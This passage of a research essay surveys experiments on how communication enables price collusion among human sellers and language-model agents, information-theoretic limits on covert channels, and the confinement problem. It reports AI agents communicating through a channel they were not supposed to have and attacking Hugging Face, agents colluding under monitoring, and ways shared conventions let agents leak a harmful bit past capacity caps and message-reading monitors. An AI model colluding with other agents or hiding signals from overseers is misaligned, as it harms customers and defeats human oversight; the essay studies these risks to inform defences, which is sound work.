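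The incident has no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 1,200 agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. According to Zeng and Rudzicz, OpenAI's report attributes the break-in primarily to one internal research model. If most of the agents were copies of that model with the same task, many might have had the same idea without reading about it. About 500 agents did not join, so access to the board was not enough to recruit everyone.

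In the experiments, the researchers decided which agents could write to which others. OpenAI's agents communicated even though they were not supposed to have a channel.

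## Experiments that limit what may be said

Economists have run laboratory experiments restricting what human sellers can say to each other for more than thirty years. The sellers are usually students paid according to their profits. The experimenter decides whether they can chat freely, choose messages from a menu, announce a price or say nothing. These experiments separate different kinds of message more cleanly than the work on AI agents, which has mostly compared having a communication channel with having none.

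### Free chat and the number of sellers

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, had groups of two, four, six or eight students set prices in a market with 300 simulated customers. Each customer bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was at most 100. Production cost nothing, and sellers tied for the lowest price shared the customers. If the students played only once, competition would push the price down to 0 or 1. They played 29 periods in silence, then 24 periods in which they could type messages to their whole group for a minute before setting prices.

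| Sellers | Average price without chat | Average price with chat | Discount factor needed to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 0.88 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once the sellers could talk. The last column comes from the grim-trigger calculation. With n sellers, one that keeps to the agreed price gets 1/n of the profit in every period, while one that undercuts slightly gets nearly all of it once, so collusion requires a discount factor δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. After the first 20 periods of each phase, the game continued with probability 5/6 per period, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. The calculation therefore implies that eight sellers were too many to collude, and that chat should have made no difference because it changes neither the profits nor what the sellers can see. With chat, the eight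 sellers' price still averaged 55, although it was falling and averaged only 39 over the last five periods.

Chat added about 75 points with four sellers, compared with 43 with two and 54 with eight. Two sellers gained less because, like the matched AI agents, they were already colluding fairly well without chat. The pattern is tentative, since there were six markets of each size. The difference between two and four sellers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), and the larger groups' gains did not differ significantly from the pairs'.

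Fonseca and Normann also ran six four-seller markets in the opposite order, with chat first and then silence. The price averaged 89.0 with chat and 67.0 after they removed it, compared with 6.0 for sellers who had never talked. Practice alone does not explain why the price stayed high, because groups that played both phases in silence averaged 2.8 and then 5.7. The price drifted downwards during the silent phase, so the effect might have worn off eventually. A regulator who compared prices before and after banning chat would have estimated that it raised the price by 22 points, whereas the comparison with sellers who had never talked gives 83 points.

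Chat was less useful for restoring collusion once it had broken down. When the price in a four-seller market with chat had fallen below 99, it returned to 100 in the next period only 9 per cent of the time. With eight sellers, it did so 1 per cent of the time.

### Announcing a price

A much narrower channel lets each seller announce a price without having to charge it. *The relative efficacy of price announcements and express communication for collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compares such announcements with free written chat and with silence. The sellers offer identical goods, and customers buy 150 − p units in total at price p. The industry can make 24 units at a cost of 10 each and any further units at 54 each. The competitive price is therefore 54 or 55, and joint profit is highest at 102, halfway between 54 and 150. Each seller chooses a price and a maximum quantity,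 so the sellers can divide the customers unequally.

Harrington and colleagues studied some markets in which the low-cost units were split equally between the sellers and others in which one seller had more of them. This difference was mild, because all the sellers would still have agreed on which of any two common prices was better, but it made announcements much less useful. Two identical sellers could coordinate on a high price by announcing it. Two unequal sellers charged more with announcements than without, but showed little sign of coordinating. Announcements did not produce coordinated high prices among more than two sellers either. Free chat produced coordinated high prices whether the sellers were equal or unequal, and however many there were.

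A possible reason is that a price does not specify how much each seller sells. For identical sellers, the obvious answer is to split the customers equally. Unequal sellers may disagree about what is fair, and they cannot negotiate by announcing prices.

Earlier experiments suggest that the effect of announcements also fades. According to Harrington and colleagues' review of that work, when sellers can announce prices, prices rise at first and then fall back to about the level without communication or slightly above it. Replacing conversation with announcements is therefore one restriction that reduces collusion among people, except perhaps between two very similar sellers.

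Charging for messages seems to increase collusion. Fonseca and Normann describe an experiment by Andersson and Wengström in which two sellers charged higher prices, and colluded more stably, when communication cost them money than when it was free. A message that costs money is no longer cheap talk, so paying for it may show that the sender is serious. A fee might also discourage idle messages that would interfere with collusion. A regulator who taxed messages to reduce their number could therefore increase collusion.

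### A menu with the necessary threat on it

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested whether sellers collude when a menu gives them all the messages that theory says they need. Two sellers play for two periods and choose between a low, a medium and a high price in each. If both always choose High, each earns 60 in the first period and 120 in the second, for a total of 180. A seller that undercuts with Medium in the first period earns 114 at once, and what it earns next depends on the response:

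- If both then choose Low, the cheat earns 30, for a total of 144, so cheating does not pay.
- If both then choose Medium, the cheat earns 90, for a total of 204, so cheating pays.

Sellers can therefore sustain high prices in the first period only by threatening to choose Low in the second. The threat is credible because, if both choose Low, neither can gain by switching alone.

The students played this game 20 times, each time with a new partner. They had no messages in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4 per cent still chose High in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then gave different groups different channels:

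| What the sellers could send | Share choosing High at the end |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost none |
| Proposed prices for the first period | Almost none |
| Proposed prices for both periods, including what to do if somebody cheats | 12% |
| Free chat before the first period | 72% |

The third group could have made the threat that collusion needed, but the punishments its members proposed were often too mild to make cheating unprofitable. In the free chat, sellers made harsh enough threats far more often. Cooper and Kühn estimate that a seller who sent such a threat was 40 per cent less likely to cheat, and one who received it 26 per cent less likely. A promise to be trustworthy made the sender 19 per cent less likely to cheat but did not have this effect on the receiver. The sellers chose their own words, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of person who makes a threat.

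A fifth group, which could also chat before the second period, colluded more than any other, and its collusion never declined. The second chat should in theory destroy collusion in this game, because both sellers earn more by forgiving cheating than by punishing it. Members of this group did impose smaller financial penalties on cheats, as the theory predicts, but they also used the second chat to scold them. Cooper and Kühn believe that the scolding took the place of the financial penalty.

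The menu might have failed only because both sellers had to pick their messages simultaneously, which makes it hard to reach an agreement. Cooper and Kühn (2016) tested this in *Communication and Cooperation* with students at another university. They first repeated the main comparison, and free chat again produced far more collusion than a menu. They then let the sellers take turns picking from the menu, either once or twice. Agreements became much more common, but choices of High did not.

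Among pairs that agreed on everything, 96 per cent agreed on the wrong plan, which was to choose High in the second period whatever happened in the first. Both sellers settled on a plan whose second step depended on the first in only 17 of 1,140 games. The share of games in which either seller sent such a conditional message fell from 33 per cent with simultaneous messages to 17 per cent with two rounds of turn-taking.

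Conditional messages were rare but worked very well. When a pair had agreed to start with High, sellers did so 44 per cent of the time if neither final message was conditional, 70 per cent if one was, and 93 per cent if both were. Many sellers who had made no threat still punished partners who cheated. After an agreement to choose High throughout, 82 per cent of sellers chose High in the second period if their partner had kept to it, but 45 per cent did if the partner had chosen Low. Cooper and Kühn conclude that the students did not see the value of a warning.

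The menu reduced collusion even though it let people say everything that collusion required. People thought about the game differently when they chose from preset messages than when they wrote their own, so the result is hard to apply to agents that might learn that a warning is useful without a conversation to prompt them.

### Past sales against conversation

Competition authorities worry about firms sharing data on their recent actions and about firms discussing their plans. Freitag, Roux and Thöni compared the two in one experiment in *Communication and Market Sharing*. Each of three sellers has a home market and chooses how much to sell there and in the other two. The price in each market is 74 minus the total amount sold there, and each unit costs 2 to make. Competition leads to a price of 20, while joint profit is highest at 38. The sellers can reach 38 if each sells only in its home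 market, or if all three sell small quotas in every market.

After each period, half of the treatments showed the sellers how much each of them had sold in every market. The other half showed each seller only its own sales and the total. Some groups also had a single free chat of three minutes, halfway through the 20 periods. These were the average prices in the second half:

| | No chat | One chat |
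|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 21.8 | 33.8 |
| Each seller's sales | 23.7 | 34.1 |

One chat raised the price from 10 to 77 per cent of the way up the scale from 20 to 38. Detailed data raised it from 10 to 21 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). In a version with four markets, which three sellers cannot divide evenly, the data had a significant effect when there was no chat. Once the sellers had talked, the data added nothing noticeable in either version.

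The chat lasted three minutes, and the sellers kept their output low until the last two periods. This fits Fonseca and Normann's finding that collusion continues after the conversation that started it ends. According to Freitag and colleagues, the most important factor was every group member's express agreement to a plan.

Detailed data may help so little because they allow a milder punishment. Each seller earns 1,296 per period when all three stay in their home markets. If one invades another's market and all three respond by competing everywhere, each earns 972. But if the victim knows who invaded, it can retaliate in the invader's home market alone, and the two then earn 1,152 each. Both lose less this way than if all three competed everywhere, so the threat of retaliation deters invasion less. Freitag and colleagues take this argument from a theoretical paper by Byford and Gans. It resembles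 the finding that real cartels sometimes did better by keeping their members' figures secret.

Some earlier experiments found that data on individual sellers even made markets more competitive. Freitag and colleagues mention one by Huck and others, who explained that sellers imitate the rival that earns the most, which tends to be the one that produces the most. Hiding these data from such sellers would help them keep prices up.

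This experiment does not show that data about the past are harmless. The theory of matching sales reports concerns sellers who cannot tell without them whether anybody has cheated. Here, even the sellers without detailed data saw the total in each market, so they could always tell when somebody had sold too much, but not who. The figures also came from the experimenter, so nobody could lie about them. The groups mostly used the chat to make plans, but they were free to discuss the past as well, so the experiment compares data with open conversation. It does not test a rule that permits talk about the past and forbids talk about the future.

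### Explicit and indirect talk

Sellers who need an agreed plan may have to state it plainly. *Communicating Cartel Intentions* (Andres and Bruttel, 2024) studied this at the University of Potsdam with pairs of sellers who each chose a price from 0 to 10. The seller with the lower price supplied all ten units, and the two split the units if their prices tied. After ten rounds, each seller said whether they would like to chat for five minutes, and then the pair played ten more rounds.

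Each pair faced one of two rules. Under the first, the chat window opened only if both sellers wanted it, and opening it counted as forming a cartel whatever they wrote. Under the second, the window always opened, and a third student acting as the competition authority read the chat, watched the prices and judged in each round whether there was a cartel. Only the second rule gave sellers a reason to avoid talking openly about prices.

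An algorithm then clustered the 74 conversations by vocabulary into 39 explicit ones, which contained many numbers and words such as "agreement" and "profit", and 35 indirect ones, which had more smileys and vague words such as "high". In a simple regression, pairs that had chatted charged 1.73 more than pairs that had not. Andres and Bruttel then controlled for whether both sellers had wanted to talk, whether they knew this about each other, and whether the conversation was explicit. With these controls, explicit talk added 1.71 to the price, while chatting itself added only 0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero.

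Here too the sellers chose their own words. A pair that already intended to collude might have written more plainly, in which case forbidding plain words would change less than the regression suggests. Some of the smaller groups in the data support this reading. In five markets, the sellers talked explicitly although they knew that at least one of them had not wanted to chat, and their price averaged 4.97. In seven other markets with explicit talk, at least one seller had also not wanted to chat, but the sellers had not learned this, and the average was 9.14. These groups are very small, but they suggest that an explicit proposal works only if the other side seems willing.

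Sellers could also signal willingness without any conversation. Among pairs in which both sellers wanted to chat, those who saw each other's answers charged about 1.5 more than those who did not, under either rule. The evidence is suggestive at best, with p-values of about 0.1. If the effect is real, seeing the other seller's "yes" raised prices nearly as much as explicit talk did.

The threat of punishment for what they wrote did little to make willing sellers more discreet. All 14 pairs in which both sellers wanted to chat talked explicitly under the first rule, and so did 13 of 17 under the second. Prices in these pairs did not differ significantly between the two rules. However, the expected fine was only 2 points a round (20 points with a 10 per cent chance of investigation), while collusion raised a seller's profit from 5 points to 50.

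The experiment also gives an idea of how well people can apply a rule about content. The students who played the competition authority agreed with a specialist in competition law in 85 per cent of cases, though they had the advantage of seeing the prices as well as the chat.

### Shorter messages and bare numbers for AI agents

Experimenters have restricted AI agents' messages in fewer ways. In one version of the double auction, Agrawal and colleagues had the five language-model sellers monitored for collusion. Sellers caught colluding were warned and then limited to five characters per message. The average trade price was $86.24, compared with $90.52 when the sellers could write freely and $87.71 when they could not message each other.

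The price under oversight was therefore $4.28 lower than with an unrestricted channel, but the cap was not necessarily the reason. Five characters are enough to write a price to the cent, such as 92.50, so a seller could still have announced prices as Harrington and colleagues' human sellers did. It could no longer argue, threaten or explain, and the evidence from people suggests that this should hinder five sellers more than two.

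The warnings may have mattered as much as the cap, or more, because a seller that has just learned it is being watched has a reason to stop colluding whatever the length of its messages. A cap can at most silence the sellers, and sellers without a channel traded at $87.71, so something other than the cap would have to explain a real further drop to $86.24. That drop may well be noise, since $86.24 is just inside the confidence interval for sessions without a channel. The cap also applied only to sellers that had been caught, so the $86.24 average includes trades by sellers that could still write at length.

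The oversight sessions both capped and warned the same sellers, so they cannot separate the effects of the cap and the warning. That would require one group of sellers that was only capped and another that was only warned.

Two studies from January and October 2026 restricted the form of messages instead of their length. They compared how language-model agents played four games when they could write in natural language, send only numbers, or send nothing. The numeric messages developed a structure only when the instructions told the agents to use the numbers to communicate. The channel's effect on play varied by model.

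This resembles the babbling that can trap reinforcement learners. Language models can escape it more easily because whoever writes the prompts can tell both sides in one sentence that the numbers mean something. Restricting messages to numbers therefore protects outsiders less if the prompt writer wants the agents to collude. Human price announcements avoid babbling because everybody knows that an announced 90 means a price of 90. A numbers-only channel could be more useful to colluders when its designer has already fixed what the numbers mean.

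### Comparisons still missing

In the human experiments, people colluded best when they could agree on a plan and say what would happen to anyone who broke it. Data about past sales helped much less. There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI agents, in which one group could discuss plans, another only past sales, and a third only threats. The closest evidence comes from Lorè and colleagues' replays, which only compared real messages with substitutes.

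A menu of messages is the restriction that worked best on people, and it would be easy to impose on programs, but it is doubtful that it would work on them. The students failed to collude because they did not think to make a harsh enough threat. Fish and colleagues' language models already reasoned about price wars without a communication channel, so they might pick the right message from the menu at once. On the other hand, scolding seems to have replaced much of the financial punishment among people, and nobody knows whether it has any effect on programs.

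Experiments also need to test whether the effect of a conversation lasts after the channel closes. The four-seller groups kept most of their high price after losing their chat, whereas the capped AI sellers in the double auction traded at about the price of sellers that had never had a channel. The comparison is unfair because the capped sellers had never colluded profitably. A better test would let AI agents talk until their prices were high and then close the channel. Because the agents are programs, the experimenter could also delete the old messages from some agents' histories while leaving the past prices in place. If prices fell only in that group, closing a channel would do little good unless the agents also lost their record of the messages.

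Among people, how much sellers gained from chat depended heavily on the number of sellers. AI experiments have varied the number of sellers or the channel, but not both in the same experiment. If AI agents resemble the students, groups of about four would have the most to gain from talking.

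## Why a small channel can be enough, and when a limit works

The cap on messages in the double auction left colluding sellers five characters each. How restrictive such a cap is depends on what the sellers need to tell each other. A hint that makes a price increase worthwhile can take a thirtieth of a bit, while dividing twenty customers between two sellers can take twenty bits.

### Measuring information in bits

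Entropy measures an agent's uncertainty. For a fact that the agent believes with probability x, the entropy in bits is

$$H(x)\;=\;-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

The entropy of an agent's belief x is 1 bit at x = 1/2, 0.88 bits at x = 0.3 and zero when the agent is certain. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy that a message causes. The exaggerating rule, for example, leaves the seller's belief at 0.5 in 60 per cent of periods and makes the seller certain in the rest, so it carries 0.88 − 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0 = 0.28 bits.

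The next table starts from a prior of 1/2 and assumes that the message is equally likely to move the belief up or down:

| Belief moves from 1/2 to | Information carried (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.531 |
| 1/4 or 3/4 | 0.189 |
| 1/3 or 2/3 | 0.082 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.029 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.007 |

Small shifts need so little information because the entropy curve is almost flat near its peak at 1/2. Halving a small shift cuts the information to about a quarter. Suppose a seller raises its price whenever it estimates the probability of strong demand to be at least 0.6. A message that carries 0.029 bits can then trigger the increase half of the time.

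A channel's capacity is the greatest mutual information per use between its input and output. A reliable channel with K possible messages has a capacity of log₂ K bits. A channel with two messages that flips each one with probability e has a capacity of 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. If it flips 40 per cent of its messages, its capacity is 0.029 bits, and a single honest message over it moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4.

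### Capping the number of messages

A receiver that can get only K different messages can form at most K posterior beliefs. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a sender under this cap. A single message can still reveal the state completely, so the cap does not limit how far a belief can move. The sender loses nothing if K is at least the number of possible states or the number of actions open to the receiver. So if the receiver is a seller that only chooses between a high and a low price, the sender can persuade it as well with one bit as with unlimited text.

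The cap on messages matters when there are more possibilities. Suppose demand is strong in exactly one of four equally likely regions. A seller raises its price in a region only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that demand is strong there, and a pricing service wants an increase in any region. With two messages, the service can say "region 1" whenever demand is strong there and sometimes when it is not, and "nowhere" otherwise. The seller then raises a price in 0.25/0.6, or about 42 per cent, of periods.

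With three messages, the service can name the strong region truthfully when it is region 1, 2 or 3, and name one of those three at random when it is region 4. Each name is then right 75 per cent of the time, so the seller raises a price in every period and a fourth message would add nothing.

Aybas and Turkel also prove a general result: reducing a sender's messages from k + 1 to k reduces its payoff by at most a share 2/(k + 1), measured from the worst payoff it can get. Going from eleven messages to ten therefore reduces the payoff by at most 18 per cent, while going from three to two can reduce it by up to 67 per cent (58 per cent in the example). The loss from removing one message is small until few remain, but the losses from many removals can add up.

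### Capping the capacity

Noise limits a sender differently, by restricting how far a single message can move a belief. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) gives an example in which half of a firm's projects are good, and investors approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. Over a reliable channel, the firm can get 4/7 of its projects approved. If the channel flips one message in four, a single message can raise the investors' belief to at most 3/4, so they approve nothing.

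If the firm has many projects and as many messages, it can overcome much of this noise by making each message depend on all the projects at once. The investors then approve up to 29.8 per cent of the projects.

Tying projects together also helps a firm that can send only a few messages. Suppose the channel is reliable but carries only one message for every two projects. If the firm discusses every other project, the investors approve 2/7 of all projects. It can instead send one message per pair, saying "good" whenever both projects are good and one time in six when only one is. After "good", each project in the pair has a 7/8 chance of being good, and the investors approve 1/3 of all projects. If the firm ties together long lists of projects, the share approved can approach 51.9 per cent, not far below the 57.1 per cent with no restriction.

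Sellers could do something similar with an ordinary summary. Suppose they operate in 15 regions, and demand in each is independently strong or weak with equal probability. A truthful one-bit report of whether demand is strong in most regions raises the probability of strong demand in each region to 0.605 or lowers it to 0.395. A seller that raises its price in a region when this probability is at least 0.6 will therefore raise all 15 prices half of the time.

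Le Treust and Tomala prove a bound that covers all such schemes. Whatever code the sender uses, the receiver sees only the output of the channel, so its entropy cannot fall by more than the capacity on average. The sender's average payoff is at most the best it could get from posteriors that respect this limit and average to the prior. With enough independent facts to report, it can get as close to that payoff as it likes. For a prior of 1/2, solving their equations gives the largest share of cases in which a receiver takes the harmful action:

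| Capacity per fact (bits) | Receiver acts at 60 per cent certainty | Receiver acts at 95 per cent certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 1% |
| 0.029 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 23% |
| 1 | 83% | 53% |

At the low end of the capacity range, harm is roughly proportional to capacity, so tightening the limit reduces harm gradually. A limit works much better against actions that require the receiver to be nearly certain. If the receiver acts when it is only 60 per cent certain, any capacity above about 0.19 bits per fact is as good as an unlimited channel.

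The bound holds for Bayesian receivers. A learning agent that takes messages at face value can move from a belief of 1/2 to certainty after one message, even if the channel flips 40 per cent of messages, so limiting capacity does not bound what such an agent will believe. The theorem also assumes that the sender commits to a rule for choosing messages. Such a sender never gains from noise because it could add the noise itself. In cheap talk, where the sender makes no such commitment, noise sometimes makes messages more informative.

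### Averages can hide a large leak

Mutual information is an average, so a sender can reveal more in some periods than in others. With an average of 0.029 bits per period, it could nudge a belief to 0.6 or 0.4 in every period, or it could reveal the fact completely in 2.9 per cent of periods and send nothing useful in the rest. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) repeats Smith's example of a system that gives away a whole secret one time in eight. Measured by mutual information, seven-eighths of the secret is still safe, but if the secret is a cryptographic key, an attacker gets the whole key one time in eight.

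Researchers on information leakage therefore also measure how much a message can improve an agent's guesses. Suppose every guess scores between 0 and 1, depending on the truth. Then K possible messages can multiply the agent's expected score by at most K, according to a theorem of Alvim and colleagues that Mestel calls the "miracle" theorem. This is because a message and a given fact cannot occur together more often than the fact itself occurs, so each message contributes at most the expected score of the best guess made without messages. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls the corresponding capacity the most robust estimate of leakage, since it covers every goal and every prior.

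A one-bit message can at most double the receiver's chance of guessing a secret. This raises the chance of guessing a four-digit code from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 5,000, but it can be enough to reveal with certainty which of two equally likely options is true, since doubling 1/2 gives 1.

The theorem is less useful for actions that can lose money. Suppose a price increase earns 4 if demand is strong and loses 6 if it is weak, so it pays only when the probability of strong demand is above 0.6. At a prior of 1/2, the seller leaves its price alone and earns 0. With one honest bit about demand, it earns 2 on average, which can't be bounded by a multiple of 0. Adding 6 to every payoff removes the negative numbers, and the seller's earnings then rise from 6 to 8. This respects the bound, but the ratio of 8 to 6 doesn't measure what the seller gains from the message.

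A stricter approach is to limit how much any single message can improve a guess. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) studies the largest factor by which one message can multiply the gain from guessing. If that factor is at most 1.1, a message cannot raise a belief from 1/2 above 0.55, so a seller that acts only at 0.6 will not act on it. A channel that flips 45 per cent of its messages meets this limit. But three such messages with independent noise raise the belief to about 0.65 if they all point the same way, so the limit has to cover all the messages about a fact together.

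An experiment with language models supports the link between information and gain. Qian (2026) published the predictions and pass marks for *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* before running the tests. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 received different signals about the state of a small world and bet on it against each other. Differences in how fast their wealth grew matched differences in how much information their stated beliefs contained, within the margin set in advance. In a 40-round market, three agents saw the same bit through sensors that were wrong 0, 10 and 25 per cent of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth in all five runs, so an advantage of about half a bit per round can be enough to win nearly all the wealth. Some of this concentration came from agents staking everything they had at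 once, since even copies with identical signals sometimes ended with very different amounts.

Qian also found that no group's wealth grew faster than the entropy of the world. This test was almost certain to pass, because with eight equally likely states, even a group that is always certain of the right one can gain only three bits per round, which equals that entropy.

A test with two signals is more relevant to a message limit. The signals carried no information separately but a full bit together, and a copy of the model that saw both recovered about 90 per cent of that bit. Someone who checks each message separately for information about a harmful fact could therefore miss what the messages reveal in combination. The experiment otherwise provides little evidence about collusion, because Qian did not vary what the agents could write to each other.

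### Agreements that take many bits

Two sellers can divide 20 customers in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, so one seller needs 20 bits to tell the other which division it proposes. If each must get ten customers, 184,756 divisions remain and 17.5 bits are enough. A seller with only ten bits could assign ten of the customers and leave the other ten to competition.

The five-character cap allowed more than this example needs. Letters and digits alone give about 60 million five-character combinations, which is enough to name any of the million divisions, provided both sellers know the code.

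Two sellers need no message to divide customers if both already expect the same convention, such as splitting customers alphabetically or each keeping the customers it has. If they know four such conventions, two bits are enough to pick one. Two copies of the same language model may well generate the same convention first. Both sellers must also be willing to accept the convention, which is less likely if their costs differ.

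A convention can replace the part of a message that settles a choice, but not the part that conveys facts only one seller knows. Suppose the most profitable division gives each of the 20 customers to the seller who can serve it more cheaply, and only seller 1 knows which seller that is. If each seller is equally likely to be the cheaper one for any customer, independently of the other customers, seller 1 must send 20 bits under any convention. A small cap is therefore most effective against agreements that depend on many private facts, and least effective against agreements where any sensible division will do.

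A cap on bits per period also becomes less effective over time. At one bit per period, the sellers finish their 20-bit division in 20 periods. Mestel studied two users who interact through a known deterministic program with a finite number of internal states. The most that one user can tell the other grows either in proportion to time, as on an ordinary chat line, or only with the logarithm of time, so that each doubling of the time adds about the same number of bits. An efficient algorithm can determine which kind of growth a program allows. Mestel's proof holds for any strategies the users choose, so an engineer could check the system that relays the messages even if nobody can predict what the agents will do.

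### Lampson's bill

The idea of limiting a channel that nobody can close comes from computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that must not pass it on to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson considers that rule quite impractical. The owner also has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, which can carry information. Restricting the bill's form can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

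Lampson proposes preventing a service from leaking information through its bill by having the customer work out the bill and the service either accept or reject it, as with an industrial purchase order. Controlling every channel this way may take a lot of resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can use fewer resources by limiting how much information the remaining channels can carry.

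### Why a bound on leaks need not bound harm

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that Lampson's cheaper option loses much of its value when the program and its owner are learning agents. The argument has four premises:

1. Some channel remains open, because the agents need it for their legitimate work.
2. The agents are strategic, meaning that the sender chooses what to leak by what the receiver can do with it.
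3. They share conventions that settle which fact a signal refers to, without using any capacity.
4. Some fact with low entropy would do great harm if it got out.

If all four hold, the channel only has to carry the value of that one fact, which may take a single bit. A guarantee that at most one bit leaks is then true but does not protect the customer.

A purchasing agent might know 10,000 yes-or-no facts about its buyer, including whether the buyer has an offer from another supplier. A program that leaked one of these facts at random would reveal that one with probability 1 in 10,000. An agent colluding with the seller's agent would choose to leak it every time, and the seller could then charge much more if the buyer had no other offer.

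Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on a channel's capacity supports a limit on harm only if the sender is not strategic, the agents lack shared conventions that could single out a harmful fact, or the capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

### How well the premises hold

Lampson's purchase order shows that people can sometimes close a channel completely without losing what they need from it. Schroeder de Witt replies that this fails when the customer cannot work out the correct bill. Sellers can still communicate through the price itself. A choice among the 15 prices in the standard simulation can carry up to 3.9 bits per period, although an unusual price reduces the sender's profit and a written message does not. Reading the messages does not fully replace closing the channel, because theoretical results show that a monitor who only reads messages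 cannot always rule out hidden signals.

Whether current agents are strategic enough depends on the task. The allies in Liar's Bar mostly sent each other what was most useful to them, but some colluders in *COLOSSEUM* failed to use their private channel even to avoid choosing the same task. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, and Schroeder de Witt points out that the planning and coordination skills needed for collusion also make agents commercially useful.

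The evidence on shared conventions is also mixed. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models reliably settled on the same obvious choice without communicating. Preliminary work suggests that agents can agree on a signalling scheme this way only when they have shared material, repeated contact or common knowledge to build on. In the number-only channels, messages developed a structure only on instruction, which is evidence against unprepared agents sharing a convention. But a firm that deploys both agents, or a prompt writer who wants collusion, can supply one.

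Schroeder de Witt gives examples of single bits that could cause serious harm if revealed, such as whether somebody has a particular diagnosis, belongs to a protected category or is likely to default on a loan, but no data on how often this happens. There seems to be no count of real cases. In collusion, one shared bit doubled the colluders' chance of winning the two-against-one game. In Awaya and Krishna's example of matching sales reports, one bit per seller per period was enough to nearly double profits.

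Those sellers already knew the rule for acting on the reports. Human sellers who had to agree on a plan first generally did worse with bare price announcements than with free chat. One bit often seems enough for sellers to carry out an agreement they already have, but seldom enough for them to reach one. A tight cap on messages should therefore help more if it is in place before the agents can agree on anything.

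A regulator who limits the channel can bring about only one of the three conditions, the one on capacity, and as stated it is too weak. If the buyer is equally likely to have another offer or not, that fact has an entropy of 1 bit. When the seller's agent raises its price once it is 60 per cent sure that the buyer has no other offer, 0.029 bits are enough to cause the increase half of the time. Cutting the channel to half a bit would easily meet the entropy condition, but the seller could still raise its price in up to 83 per cent of cases. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard, that the channel carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact, and these calculations support it.

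## What restrictions cost, and what else reduces collusion

A limit on messages strict enough to stop one harmful bit may also stop agents from doing their work. Whoever sets the limit needs to know how much of that work depends on messages, and whether other measures would reduce collusion while disrupting the work less.

### When the same influence serves work and harm

Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, work out when an organisation can be both well coordinated and safe. They model people in institutions such as banks and police departments. Each member has a threshold, the amount of pressure from colleagues that would push them into harmful behaviour. An outside shock first causes as many as k members to behave harmfully, and each of them then puts pressure on the others. Members who start behaving harmfully never stop.

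The organisation also has to function, so each member must have a group of at most r colleagues who can direct them, with a combined influence of at least Λ. Harris and Topaz assume that the influence colleagues use to direct someone is the same influence that can draw that person into harm. If r colleagues have a combined influence of Λ, the k strongest of them must hold at least a share k/r of it. The worst-case pressure on every member is therefore at least

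$$\Gamma=\frac{\min(k,r)}{r}\,\Lambda .$$

Some design meets the coordination requirement and withstands every shock of up to k members if and only if Γ is below the lowest threshold in the organisation.

In their example with five members, each member has two colleagues with a combined influence of 0.8. At least one of them must have an influence of 0.4 or more, so one harmful colleague can exert that much pressure, and two can exert the full 0.8. If the most easily swayed member has a threshold of 0.5, some arrangement withstands any one harmful member, but none withstands every pair. Spreading the 0.8 evenly over all four colleagues would protect against every pair, because any two colleagues could then exert only 0.4. But directing a member would take four colleagues instead of two.

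Harris and Topaz point out that the tension disappears if coordination and harm use separate channels. Designers of AI agents can sometimes arrange this. A seller's agent needs to write to its own warehouse but seldom to a rival's agent, so limiting its recipients hinders its work little. Agents that share a project, however, need to write to the same agents they might collude with. The model also describes members who give in to pressure, so it fits cases where a few agents recruit the rest better than cases where two sellers collude because both profit.

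An organisation that fails the test can weaken its members' influence on one another or reduce the pressure that its own rules and incentives put on them. In Harris and Topaz's example, either change has to close a gap of 0.3. At invented costs of $5 per unit for weakening influence and $2 per unit for reducing pressure, the first would cost $1.50 and the second $0.60. Their calculation does not require the organisation to remain well coordinated after the change, so it leaves out the coordination that could be lost by weakening influence.

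### How much agents need to say

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, measured how well language models work together when each has half of the information. Two copies of a model had to find a route through a 6 × 6 maze. Each saw a map with about half of the cells hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents could send each other any messages for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on each move. For comparison, a single agent received both maps.

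Nearly all of the 32 models did worse on the maze task in pairs than alone, although the pair had the same information as the single agent. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The mistake was not immediately obvious because the start and the goal, (1, 1) and (5, 5), are the same cells in either order. Letting a stronger model begin the conversation before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap, perhaps because the first few messages settle how the agents describe the maze.

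These agents struggled even with unlimited text, so a tight cap would probably make their work worse. The experiment can't show how much worse, because every pair had the same unrestricted channel. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need fewer words. Some restrictions might help. A fixed format that always put the row first would have prevented the Grok mistake, but agreed meanings also make a channel more useful to colluders.

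### What competitors may tell each other

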